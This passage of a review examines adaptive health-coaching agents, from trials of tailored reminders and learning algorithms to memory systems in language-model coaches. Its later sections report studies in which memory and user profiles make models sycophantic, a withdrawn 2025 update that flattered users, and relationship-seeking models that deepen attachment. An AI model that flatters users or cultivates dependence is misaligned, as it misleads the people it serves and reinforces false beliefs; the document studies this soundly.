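An adaptive agent could, in principle, address most causes of a weaker response. It could move a badly timed reminder, send fewer reminders, or stop suggesting runs to someone who now swims. To find out whether this helps, researchers need to compare the agent with an identical one that has adaptation switched off. Many have instead compared adaptive support with no support. Suppose John runs on 20% of days without a reminder, 28% with a fixed one and 30% with one that takes account of the weather and his diary. The adaptive reminder adds 10 percentage points compared with no reminder, but a fixed one would have added 8 of them.

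### Tailoring to the moment

The VALENTINE trial sent heart patients texts for six months, each tailored to the time of day, the day of the week, the weather and the patient's stage of rehabilitation. About half the texts used the patient's preferred name. Some texts suggested a short walk and others a break from sitting. Atluri and colleagues tested whether these differences affected how many steps patients took in the next hour. In the table, a ratio of 1.10 means the first kind of text led to 10% more steps than the second.

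| Comparison over six months | Apple Watch (95% CI) | Fitbit (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Name or no name | 0.99 (0.93–1.04) | 0.99 (0.93–1.06) |
| Weekend or weekday | 0.97 (0.90–1.05) | 0.95 (0.87–1.03) |
| Lunchtime or afternoon | 1.02 (0.93–1.12) | 1.11 (0.99–1.24) |
| Walking or less sitting | 1.08 (1.00–1.17) | 1.00 (0.92–1.08) |

The result for names is fairly firm, since the confidence intervals exclude gains larger than 4% to 6%. In the first month, when the texts worked best, those with a name did slightly worse than those without, though the difference was not significant. The result for timing is less certain. During that month, Fitbit users seemed to respond more at lunchtime than in the afternoon (ratio 1.35, 95% CI 1.00 to 1.82), but Apple Watch users showed no clear difference.

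Some groups of patients seemed more responsive than others. For example, Apple Watch users under 65 responded more than older ones in the first month, but Fitbit users did not show the same pattern. Five of the 64 comparisons showed significant differences, and chance alone would produce about three.

The trial didn't compare tailored texts with generic ones, so it can't show whether tailoring helps. Atluri and colleagues note that meta-analyses, mostly of people without heart disease, have found tailored texts more effective than generic ones. They suggest that patients may want texts to reflect their health goals, recent activity or work schedule, none of which the trial used.

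*Engagement-Supportive Mechanisms in Stress-Focused Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Maminimini, Piffer and Gabrielli, 2026) reviews 32 studies of digital support for stress and related problems, including some that directly compared adaptive and fixed versions. In a six-week trial of stress support at work, people stuck to the programme better when its timing depended on their situation than when it followed a fixed schedule. But in an exercise game for adolescents, players whose story adapted to them played for less time and completed fewer sessions than those with a fixed story. On a mental-health website, asking visitors extra questions to tailor the content made more of them leave.

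Another trial in the review supports letting users say when they want help. Over 18 days, people with depressive symptoms rated prompts as better timed and more helpful when they had said they needed support than when their distress had crossed a threshold.

### Whether a learning agent has learned anything

Oralytics, the toothbrushing app described earlier, kept updating its estimates of when prompts helped. Its trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024. An engineering fault spoiled the data from seven of the 79 participants, leaving 72 for analysis.

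A learning algorithm can appear to have personalized its support when it has only responded to chance. Suppose John happens to walk more after the first few prompts he receives at work. The algorithm raises its estimate of how effective prompts are there and sends him more of them at work. Ghosh and colleagues developed a resampling test to check whether apparent personalization in HeartSteps could be due to this kind of chance. Trella and colleagues applied the method to Oralytics.

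1. They chose a situation, such as an evening when someone had recently brushed poorly and received few prompts.
2. For each weekly update in the real trial, they divided the algorithm's estimate of a prompt's benefit in that situation by the standard deviation of the estimate. An estimate of 6 with a standard deviation of 3, for example, gives a score of 2. The sequence of scores shows what the algorithm appeared to learn.
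3. They used the trial data to build a simulated version of each of the 72 people. They then changed the simulation so that a prompt had no benefit in the chosen situation.
4. They ran the whole trial again 500 times with these simulated people. Each time, the algorithm made new random choices and learned from the results.
5. They compared the real scores with the simulated ones. If the real scores moved well away from the simulated range, chance was an unlikely explanation. If they stayed within it, the algorithm might have learned nothing.

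The team tested 16 situations and highlighted three.

| Situation | What the algorithm seemed to learn | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Evening, about 28 seconds of good brushing, prompts at 20% of recent decision points, app not opened the day before | A prompt helps | Unlikely |
| Morning, about 100 seconds of good brushing, prompts at 45% of recent decision points, app opened the day before | A prompt does not help | Unlikely |
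| Morning, about 28 seconds of good brushing, prompts at 45% of recent decision points, app not opened the day before | A prompt helps | Yes |

The algorithm's scores for the poor brushers with frequent morning prompts rose during the trial, so it seemed to be learning. The test is needed because simulations in which prompts had no benefit produced very similar scores.

The other two findings are plausible, since someone who brushes badly and has had few prompts has more to gain from another. However, the design of the algorithm's reward may partly explain them. The reward takes off points for prompting people who already brush well and have had many prompts, and the algorithm's simple model could extend that penalty to similar situations. The test also depends on the simulated people behaving like the real ones.

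Even if the agent did learn, the trial cannot show whether people brushed better than they would have with a fixed schedule, because everyone had the learning version. Trella and colleagues leave the trial's main health analysis to a separate publication.

The trial also shows how an adaptive agent can become a fixed one. Every morning, the system drew up a new 70-day schedule of prompts for each person, but the phone downloaded it only when the person opened the app. Until then, the phone followed the old schedule. This kept prompts going on four days when the learning service was down, but it also meant that the agent stopped adapting to anyone who stopped opening the app. These may have been the people whose support most needed to change.

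### Pausing when the user goes quiet

Another approach is to send fewer messages when users don't respond. Wysa for Chronic Pain is a chatbot app for people who have long-term pain along with depression or anxiety. By default, it notifies users every morning to plan activities and every evening to review them.

In *Optimizing Usability of Digital Health Interventions for Nondigitally Native Adults* (Cheng, Gou and colleagues, 2026), 42 people aged 45 or over tried the app for up to an hour and commented on possible changes. Most liked the idea of cutting notifications for people who were not responding, so that they wouldn't give up on the app. They disagreed about how far to go, and one man said that some people need "a little bit more persistence" while others "may need more space".

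The trial protocol, *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Cheng, Abraham and colleagues, 2025), sets out the rules.

| What the user does | How the app responds |
|---|---|
| Does not use the app for 24 hours | Sends a message about a problem the user has mentioned, with a link to a relevant tool |
| Does not use the app for 7 days | Announces a pause, which the user can decline by opting back in; stops all notifications for 3 days; then suggests a tool and resumes the old schedule |
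| Responds only in the morning or only in the evening | Drops the other notification and moves its task to the time that works |
| Ignores both notifications but opens the app at other times | Replaces them with one personalized suggestion a day |
| Reports worse symptoms in a weekly questionnaire | Returns to two notifications a day unless the user opts out |

The pause has the advantage that the app doesn't need to detect why someone has stopped using it. But the pause is short, and the old schedule then resumes. If the seven-day count restarts after each pause, someone who never comes back will still get ordinary notifications on seven days out of every ten. The rule for worse symptoms overrides the pause, but it depends on a questionnaire that people are unlikely to fill in if depression has made them stop using the app.

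The first planned trial will last four weeks and compare 29 people who have these rules with 29 who have the same app without them. Later trials will last 12 weeks and randomize people each time a rule applies, while a control group keeps the ordinary app. Unlike VALENTINE and Oralytics, this design includes a comparison with a fixed agent.

However, its main measure is use, so the pause counts as a success if the person opens the app within four days. Someone who stopped using the app because their pain had eased, and who welcomed the pause, would count as a failure.

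Cheng and colleagues will also measure depression and anxiety. They plan to compare the rules that would most increase use with the rules that would most reduce symptoms. If the rules differ, that will be direct evidence that use is a poor measure of what people want from the app. The first participant joined in June 2025, and the team expected to finish recruiting in 2026. The protocol contains no results.

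### Language-model coaches

*Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs* (Wang, Griffith and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging comparison, between a sleep coach called HealthGuru and a simpler chatbot. Sixteen people wore a ring that tracked their sleep and activity. After 16 days of observation, they used each chatbot for 20 days, in an order that varied between people. Both chatbots could analyse the ring's data and answer questions about it. HealthGuru also used motivational techniques such as goal setting, and a bandit algorithm chose which activities it suggested based on the time, the weather and the person's past sleep scores.

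| Measure | Simpler chatbot | HealthGuru | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sleep per night | 6.48 hours | 6.84 hours | 0.03 |
| Ring's activity score | 71.4 | 75.4 | 0.03 |
| Ring's sleep score | 75.3 | 78.3 | 0.48 |
| Median share of recommendations followed | 37% | 48% | 0.04 |
| Share of days on which people used it | 31% | 39% | 0.03 |

An extra 22 minutes of sleep a night is a result users would care about, and it measures more than whether they liked the chatbot. But the paper gives the same test statistic and p-value for sleep time and activity, so one set may be a copying error. The ring's sleep score, which the bandit algorithm was designed to raise, did not differ significantly.

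The algorithm also had little time to learn. People used HealthGuru on about eight of the 20 days each (39%). If the improvement was real, it probably came more from the conversation and the weather-aware suggestions than from anything the algorithm learned about each person. When one user told the chatbot he was recovering from COVID, it replaced a suggested walk with gentle stretching. That change took a single message, whereas a learning algorithm would have needed many nights of data.

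The number of people using the simpler chatbot each day fell significantly over the 20 days, while the number using HealthGuru did not. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of sustained interest, but 20 days is too short to show whether that interest would last for months.

Warmth may be another reason people keep listening to a language-model coach. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) built three versions of a WhatsApp exercise coach. All three remembered earlier conversations and made personal plans. One avoided empathy, another used the language model's ordinary manner, and the third responded to emotional cues in ways based on how health professionals reply to patients. Participants talked to the coach every two days for six weeks and switched versions each week.

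The analysis covers 13 of the 33 people who started. They reported an average of 4,741 steps a day with the version that avoided empathy, 5,217 with the ordinary one and 4,885 with the most empathetic one. These differences were not significant, and many participants had not noticed that the versions differed.

Empathy may have had a subtler effect. People's intention to follow the advice rose faster with the most empathetic version than with the one that avoided empathy, by 0.011 points a day on a five-point scale, or about half a point over six weeks. But average intention was slightly lower with the most empathetic version (4.23 versus 4.36).

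Li and colleagues also report that fewer people dropped out while using the most empathetic version. Of the 18 who dropped out, nine had last talked to the version without empathy, six to the ordinary one and three to the most empathetic one. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in five.

Steps rose by about 69 a day whichever version people used, which adds up to about 2,900 over six weeks. The trial had no group without a coach, so the rise could be due to the season or to people reporting their steps every two days.

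The participants' complaints are more informative about alignment than the averages. One person recovered from an ankle injury and told the coach to stop treating it as an obstacle, but the coach failed to update its memory. Another received weekend suggestions to take breaks from a desk they used only on weekdays. More empathy would not have solved either problem. In the Bloom trial, too, adding a language-model coach greatly increased the time people spent in the app but did not clearly increase their activity.

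### Effect sizes and study lengths

Recent reviews give no reliable figure for how much adaptation helps. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions to Reduce Sedentary Behavior and Promote Physical Activity* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 studies of people with chronic diseases, which were too varied to combine into one estimate. All were feasibility or pilot studies with between 8 and 108 participants, and the programmes typically lasted 2 to 12 weeks. VALENTINE was the largest and longest study. Six studies reported preliminary signs of increased activity. Most programmes followed simple fixed rules, such as sending a prompt after 20 minutes of sitting.

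The stress studies were also short. Of the 32 that Maminimini and colleagues reviewed, 13 lasted about four weeks or less, seven lasted five to eight weeks and three lasted nine to twelve. One tracked use for up to 24 weeks, and the other eight had no conventional fixed length. Only ten assessed people after the main study period ended.

Small samples are as much of a problem as short trials. Zeng and colleagues' estimate for digital activity programmes, described earlier, was 0.14 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, an ordinary two-group trial needs this many people in each group:

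n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.14² = 800

An adaptive agent's advantage over a fixed one is probably smaller than the effect of a whole programme, so a trial might need even more people to detect it. The first Wysa trial, with 29 people in each group, can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. Studies that compare people with themselves need fewer participants, but 13 or 16 is still very few.

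The table shows how far researchers have tested each approach against a fixed agent.

| Approach | Comparison with a fixed agent | Length | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed if-then rules | These are the fixed agent | Typically 2–12 weeks | Activity or sitting time |
| Tailoring to context, VALENTINE | None; compared with no text | Six months | Steps in the next hour |
| Tailoring to context, workplace stress trial | Yes | Six weeks | Adherence to the programme |
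| Online learning, Oralytics | None in the trial | 70 days | Brushing quality |
| Pausing after silence, Wysa | Yes, but no results in the protocol | 4 weeks, then 12 | Mainly use, with symptoms as a later outcome |
| Language-model coaching, HealthGuru | A simpler chatbot | 20 days on each | Sleep, activity and use |
| Language-model coaching, Bloom | The same app without the coach | Four weeks | Activity and use |
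| Empathetic coaching | The same coach with less empathy | Six weeks, switching weekly | Reported steps and intentions |

A longer and larger trial could still lead to the wrong conclusion if it used the same measure throughout. If that measure were step count, an adaptive agent that helped John switch from running to swimming would score lower than a fixed one that kept sending him out to run. To credit the adaptive agent for adapting to his new goal, researchers would have to ask John every month what he was trying to do and measure his progress towards that.

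## Whether memory, long use and updates change how language-model agents treat a user

Unlike the exercise coach mentioned earlier, which kept treating a healed ankle as an obstacle, a language-model coach can learn of a change from a single message, but only if it remembers the message. Memory can also make an agent too agreeable if stored information about the user's beliefs makes it less likely to disagree. The provider can replace the model or the memory software even if the user changes nothing.

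Some of the evidence comes from tests with simulated users or real people's chat histories. The rest comes from trials that follow people for several weeks, and only these trials measure what happens to the people.

### How persistent memory works

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. It answers from its training and its context, which is the text it receives along with the user's latest message. A developer could put every earlier conversation into the context, but months of chat can run to hundreds of pages. Persistent memory is software that keeps a shorter record and supplies parts of it later. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, describe how the common systems work:

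1. **Extraction.** A language model picks short statements out of a conversation, such as "John runs at 7 a.m. three days a week".
2. **Storage.** The software saves them as plain text (as Mem0 does) or as a network of linked facts (Zep). A third system, MemOS, also records details such as the period a fact applies to.
3. **Retrieval.** When John starts a new conversation, the software looks for stored statements that are relevant to his message.
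4. **Insertion.** It adds them to the context, often as a list of memories above his question, and the model writes its answer.

A simpler design keeps one file of notes, which the agent rereads in full every time.

Suppose John mentions in March that he has joined a swimming pool. Extraction may save the membership but not the fact that he would now rather swim than run. If he later asks what to do tomorrow morning, retrieval may find a January entry about his morning runs, because it resembles his question more closely than the entry about the pool does. Insertion then presents the January entry as current, and the agent plans a run.

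Memory can preserve a mistaken belief in the same way. If John says that sore shins are a sign of progress and the coach corrects him, the system that extracts memories from their conversation may save his claim without the correction.

### Simulated users whose preferences change

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Occasionally, a life event changed some of a user's preferences, and the user mentioned the event but not the new preferences. For example, one user liked philosophical discussion in the form of questions, but preferred direct advice after she became a chief executive. The tested model then had to choose the reply that suited her best from five options, one of which suited her old preference.

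The most accurate of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The low scores exaggerate the problem of outdated preferences. The questions were deliberately hard because the team kept only those that five models had answered wrongly without the history. On average, 29.2% of wrong answers matched the old preference, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. Accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. All 25 models showed both patterns, so outdated preferences did cause some errors, but most errors had other causes.

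In a smaller test that isolates the problem better, the team gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the relevant conversations for 200 questions. The models had to infer what had changed, and they scored 27% and 58%. When the team added one sentence in which the user stated the change, the scores rose by 22 and 11 points.

Memory software made little difference on changed preferences. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with Mem0 and 19.3% with the full history. A keyword search found the conversation about the relevant life event for 18.5% of questions, no better than picking turns at random (22.1%). A message about a new job rarely resembles a later question about something else, even if the job has changed the best answer.

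It is unclear whether an agent should try harder to infer such changes. To make the simulation realistic, the team also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Participants described an experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again afterwards. In 17.5% of 470 cases, between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may have been ordinary fluctuation. If someone had six such experiences in three months, about one would change several preferences this much, so an agent that rewrote John's goals after every piece of news would usually be wrong. It would do better to ask him whether his goals had changed.

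Another benchmark, in *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested preferences about how an agent should help, such as whether it should ask before acting or send unprompted reminders. It ran four simulated users through 99 sessions each over four simulated months. Each user changed five preferences, each time after an action by the agent had an unwelcome result. The table shows averages across four language models.

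| Memory | Correct both before and after a change | Correct in both work and personal life when the two differed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 21.8% |
| MemOS | 10.8% | 19.9% |
| Mem0 | 14.2% | 22.2% |
| Search of past messages | 15.0% | 20.8% |
| File of notes, read in full | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| None, but the agent is told the current preference | 98.3% | 99.5% |

Only the notes file clearly helped the agent follow changes, and even with it the agent failed on three out of four. The file also led the agent to apply some preferences in the wrong context, such as applying a rule from the user's personal life to their work.

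In one case, a simulated user had objected to an unprompted reminder. All four memory systems had stored the objection, but only the notes file showed it to the model. With the other three, the model chose frequent outreach again. One of those three, the search of past messages, returned the old reminder without the complaint. A support agent with that kind of memory could retrieve its old seven o'clock reminders to John without his request to stop them.

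*VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes a similar difference for one simulated user. A language model kept revising a summary about her and crossed out her old tastes for spicy food and pork. This summary worked better for her than a system that searched separate records.

Memory software can also look for signs of change. The method in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) compares a short-term average of a user's preferences with a long-term one. In an invented example, the agent scores each conversation 1 if John shows an interest in running and 0 if he does not, and updates its long-term average M like this:

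new M = 0.9 × old M + 0.1 × latest score

Suppose both averages start at 1. After one conversation that doesn't mention running, the average of the last five is 0.8 and M is 0.9, a gap of 0.1. After five such conversations, the short-term average is 0 and M is 0.59, a gap large enough to suggest a lasting change. But John might have stopped talking about running because it had become routine, so the gap doesn't prove that he has changed his mind, though it is another reason to ask him.

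Researchers who create simulated users can score an agent's responses because they know what each user wants. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) argues that most such tests leave out the conflicting signals and delayed feedback of real use over weeks or months. *AlpsBench* (2026), which uses real dialogues and expert-checked memories, also finds that current models have difficulty with users' changing preferences.

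### Simulated users with mistaken beliefs

Bensal and colleagues tested whether memory makes models sycophantic. They built 598 cases from questions about science, medicine and everyday morality. In each case, a simulated user expressed a mistaken view in conversation with an assistant, and a model later answered a related multiple-choice question. The team measured how often a correct answer changed to the one the user's mistake favoured:

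sycophancy rate = correct answers that switch to the user's mistaken option ÷ answers that were correct without any history

If a model answers 90 questions correctly on its own and 36 of those answers switch, the rate is 40%. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

| What the model received | Moral questions | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| The full earlier conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Memories from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
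| Memories from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

The model mostly kept to its position when it could read the whole conversation. Extracted memories increased sycophancy much more, probably because they recorded the user's view without the context that corrected it. All five models in the study became more sycophantic with memory. The effect was much smaller for science and medicine, so a coaching agent might be less likely to accept John's mistakes about anatomy than his excuses for breaking a promise to a running partner.

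The simulated user's reply to a correction made a large difference. When the assistant criticised the mistaken view but the user did not give way, Mem0's rate on moral questions was 42.1%, almost the same as when the assistant had been supportive (43.7%). When the user accepted the correction, the rate fell to 6.9%. A coach that has explained why shin pain calls for rest could therefore ask John what he now plans to do, which would give the memory system a statement from him to store.

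The team also tried three changes to Mem0 and checked that it could still recall facts from long conversations.

| Change | Sycophancy on moral questions | Accuracy on the recall test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warn the model that memories may be opinions or mistakes | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Extract from the assistant's replies as well | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Store a prose summary instead of separate facts | 12.8% | 75.7% |

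The summary worked best, although its rate was still about twice that of the full conversation. It also had no way to reconcile new information with old summaries, so Bensal and colleagues expect it to get worse as conversations accumulate. Over months, an agent with this fix might flatter John less but still plan runs for him even though he now swims. When the software extracted the assistant's replies, it often recorded the assistant's correction as part of what the user believed.

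### Tests with real conversation histories

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used the conversations of 38 students at US colleges. For two weeks, the students used a chatbot that ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept everything in one continuous conversation. They asked it questions they would normally have asked a chatbot, and on average sent 90 messages over 10 different days.

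The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each request ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Another language model judged the replies, and its verdicts matched the majority of three human judges in 81.5% of a sample.

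Each model answered under three conditions: with no history, with a student's full conversation, and with a short memory profile that a language model had written from that conversation.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without history | Change with the full conversation | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
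| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The changes are estimates from a regression that controlled for the student's gender, the student's politics and how well the model understood the student. Agreement rose in four of the five models, and the profile had the largest effect in three of those four.

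The profile may not account for all of the rise in agreement. It came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues think the instruction may have mattered more than the information. Context length may also have contributed. Conversations unrelated to the student raised agreement by 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 points in Llama 4 Scout. In both models, this was more than half of the rise seen with the student's own conversation.

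The histories were real, but the requests for advice did not come from the students. The researchers also tested the models only once, with the complete history, so the study does not show whether agreement grows from week to week. Zewe reports in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that the team suggested developers let users adjust how much a model personalizes its answers in long conversations.

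### When a user profile leads to more agreement

Two other studies from 2026 suggest that the effect depends on the agent's role and on where the profile appears. Both used invented users.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, separate warmth from agreement. An agent can acknowledge that a user is tired and still tell him that his plan is bad. They gave nine models randomly chosen descriptions of a user's age, job, personality and other traits. The descriptions made the models warmer when they advised on personal questions, but also more willing to challenge how the user saw the problem. In debates where the models acted as the user's equals, the descriptions made them more open to the user's position. The researchers also ran longer debates with only one model, which gave up its position more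 often when the other side's arguments drew on personal experience.

The advice study also used posts from the same Reddit forum as Jain and colleagues, but the descriptions did not significantly change how often models held the user responsible. This could be because Kelley and Riedl used random descriptions and did not tell the models to personalize, unlike Jain and colleagues, who used profiles of real students and did give that instruction.

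A support agent is often both an adviser and a friend. John's coach is an adviser when it plans his week and more like a friend when it jokes with him about Monday mornings. If the pattern holds outside these tests, the coach may give in to him more easily in the friendly conversations, even though he could use them to talk it out of the plan.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreement is often right. If John says he needs a rest day after a long run, a coach that agrees isn't flattering him. They therefore labelled the claims in 3,298 test messages by how well founded they were, and counted agreement as flattery only when the claim called for correction or caution. Each of 14 models answered the messages with and without a profile of the simulated user.

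| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| A matching profile directly before it | +6.97 points |
| A matching profile, then a long conversation with the same simulated user | +3.53 points |
| A matching profile, then a long conversation about science and mathematics | +2.42 points |
| A long conversation about science and mathematics | −1.45 points |

The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. The average increase is far below the 45 points that Jain and colleagues found for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the messages, models and definitions all differed. Unrelated text slightly reduced agreement here but increased it in two of the models Jain and colleagues tested.

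The profile's effect weakened when a long conversation separated it from the message. The effect would not necessarily fade over months of use, because an agent with persistent memory can insert the profile again at the start of every new conversation, close to the user's first question, where its effect was strongest.

Models also agreed inappropriately more often with users who seemed closed to disagreement. Without any profile, they did so for 34.2% of messages from these users and 14.0% of messages from users who seemed very open to disagreement. John could lower this risk by asking the coach at setup to object when he is making excuses.

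### What happened to people over several weeks

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest controlled test of flattery over time. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters such as relationships and habits with it every other day for three weeks. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations, so any effect of their style did not depend on a stored profile of the user.

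| Outcome after three weeks | Sycophantic chatbot compared with neutral chatbot |
|---|---|
| Preference for advice from close friends and family over the chatbot | 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
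| Intellectual humility (willingness to accept that one may be wrong) | No significant difference |

The two significant effects were small, about 0.2 standard deviations each, and the researchers had classed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure. Still, these effects suggest that flattery can affect more than the conversation. People felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot as the weeks went on, although it remembered nothing about them. A user's growing sense of being understood is therefore poor evidence that an agent has an accurate model of that user.

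People may also come to ask for different things. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) examined about 140,000 messages from the chat histories of 52 people. Among subjective personal questions, the share in which people sought a judgement or decision from the AI rose over time. The participants had underestimated how often they did this, and many were unhappy when they found out. In a separate set of 95,000 messages from a longitudinal study, people who had used sycophantic or biased chatbots made more of these requests. If John starts by asking his coach how to plan his week and later asks whether he should run at all, he may have given it a role he didn't intend.

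*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. The trial assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. Fang and colleagues report that people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but these people may have used it more because they were already struggling. OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), adds that participants received $100 for completing the study, so their use may not reflect what people do at home.

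This null result does not show that chatbots are harmless, because the trial compared different kinds of chatbot use with one another. With about 327 people for each type of voice or conversation, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed smaller effects.

*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a much larger French experiment, in which researchers asked half of 12,365 adults to have personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days while the other half lived as usual. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. These effects may have been very small, because a trial of this size can detect differences as small as 0.05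 standard deviations and the article does not report effect sizes.

A chatbot may also fail to help. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers asked 296 first-year students to text another student, talk to a supportive chatbot or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Longer studies have so far been observational. 404 Media reports on one that followed more than 2,000 people for a year and linked heavier chatbot use with loneliness, but that link cannot show which came first.

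Users can also become more attached to an agent while enjoying it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports trials in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a closer or more distant relationship with users. People liked the relationship-seeking versions at first, but the appeal faded with repeated use, even as their distress at separation and demand for future companionship grew. A provider that saw people coming back could easily mistake this attachment for satisfaction.

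None of these trials tested an agent that supported a goal the user had set, such as running three times a week. Their results matter most for users like the gym-goer who exercises for companionship. A coach that is pleasant to talk to could keep such a person exercising but make them less inclined to find a running partner.

### When the provider changes the model

An update can suddenly change how an agent treats a user, even when the user's goals, habits and stored profile stay the same. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, the kind of training signal discussed earlier. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite the company's post-mortem when they warn that sycophancy can erode trust and reinforce false or harmful beliefs.

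Testing a new version on users may not reveal the problem. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 500 people had short conversations with sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without knowing which was which. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, so a provider using this test to pick its next model would have picked that one. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

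In the relationship-seeking trials, engagement and people's attachment to the model both peaked when it was moderately relationship-seeking. A company that adjusted its coach's personality to increase use could therefore make users more attached without intending to.

Model comparisons published in 2026 give some idea of how much an update could change an agent's behavior. In Jain and colleagues' study, GPT 5.1 was far less likely than GPT 4.1 Mini to take the user's side, with or without a memory profile. If a provider moved John's coach from the older model to the newer one, the coach would become much more willing to tell him he was wrong.

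The ability to follow a change of preference also varies between models. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, HY4-Preview was correct both before and after 38.3% of preference changes, compared with 11.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash using the same notes-file design. A provider that switched to a cheaper model could therefore make its agent worse at keeping up with users, even if the memory software stayed the same. Replacing the memory software could matter just as much, since GPT-5.2 was more than twice as sycophantic on moral questions with Mem0 as with Zep.

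These comparisons do not track a real product through an update, and a new model can improve an agent as well as harm it. But even an improvement can disrupt support that someone relies on. If John's coach has almost always taken his side for three months and an update makes it more honest, he may feel that it has turned against him and stop using it, even though its advice has improved.

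## How erosion can be detected while the agent is in use

If John stops opening his coach after an update, the provider can't tell from that alone whether he stopped because of the update or because he no longer needs help. It can narrow the possibilities by combining three signals: how much he uses the coach, whether he is making progress on his goal, and whether he still says the goal is his.

| Use | Progress on the goal | Still endorses the goal | What this suggests |
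|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | Good | Yes | Success: he needs the agent less |
| Steady | Good | Yes | The support suits him, though he might do as well without it |
| Falling | Poor | Yes | Ineffective support |
| Steady or rising | Poor | Yes | Ineffective support, or an agent that serves use instead of the goal |
| Steady or falling | Poor | No | A stale user model |
| Any | Good | No | A stale user model, with the agent holding him to a goal he has given up |
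| Falling | Unknown | No answer | Any of the above |

The combination of steady use, poor progress and continued endorsement is the hardest to interpret. John may be trying hard with a plan that doesn't suit him, or he may enjoy chatting to an undemanding coach. If his use rose after a change to the agent while his running stayed the same, the second explanation is more likely.

The app's logs provide the first signal. The second requires a measure that fits the user's goal. For example, a step count doesn't track a swimmer's progress. The only way to get the third is to ask the user.

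### Short goal checks

The monthly check-in suggested earlier would supply the third signal. How soon it reveals a change depends on how often the agent asks and how often the user answers. If checks come every T weeks, the user answers a share r of them, and goals change at random times, the average delay before the agent learns of a change is:

delay = T ÷ 2 + T × (1 − r) ÷ r

With a monthly check (T = 4) that John answers 80% of the time, the delay is 2 + 1 = 3 weeks. Asking weekly would lengthen the delay to 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 weeks if he got so tired of the questions that he answered only 20% of the time.

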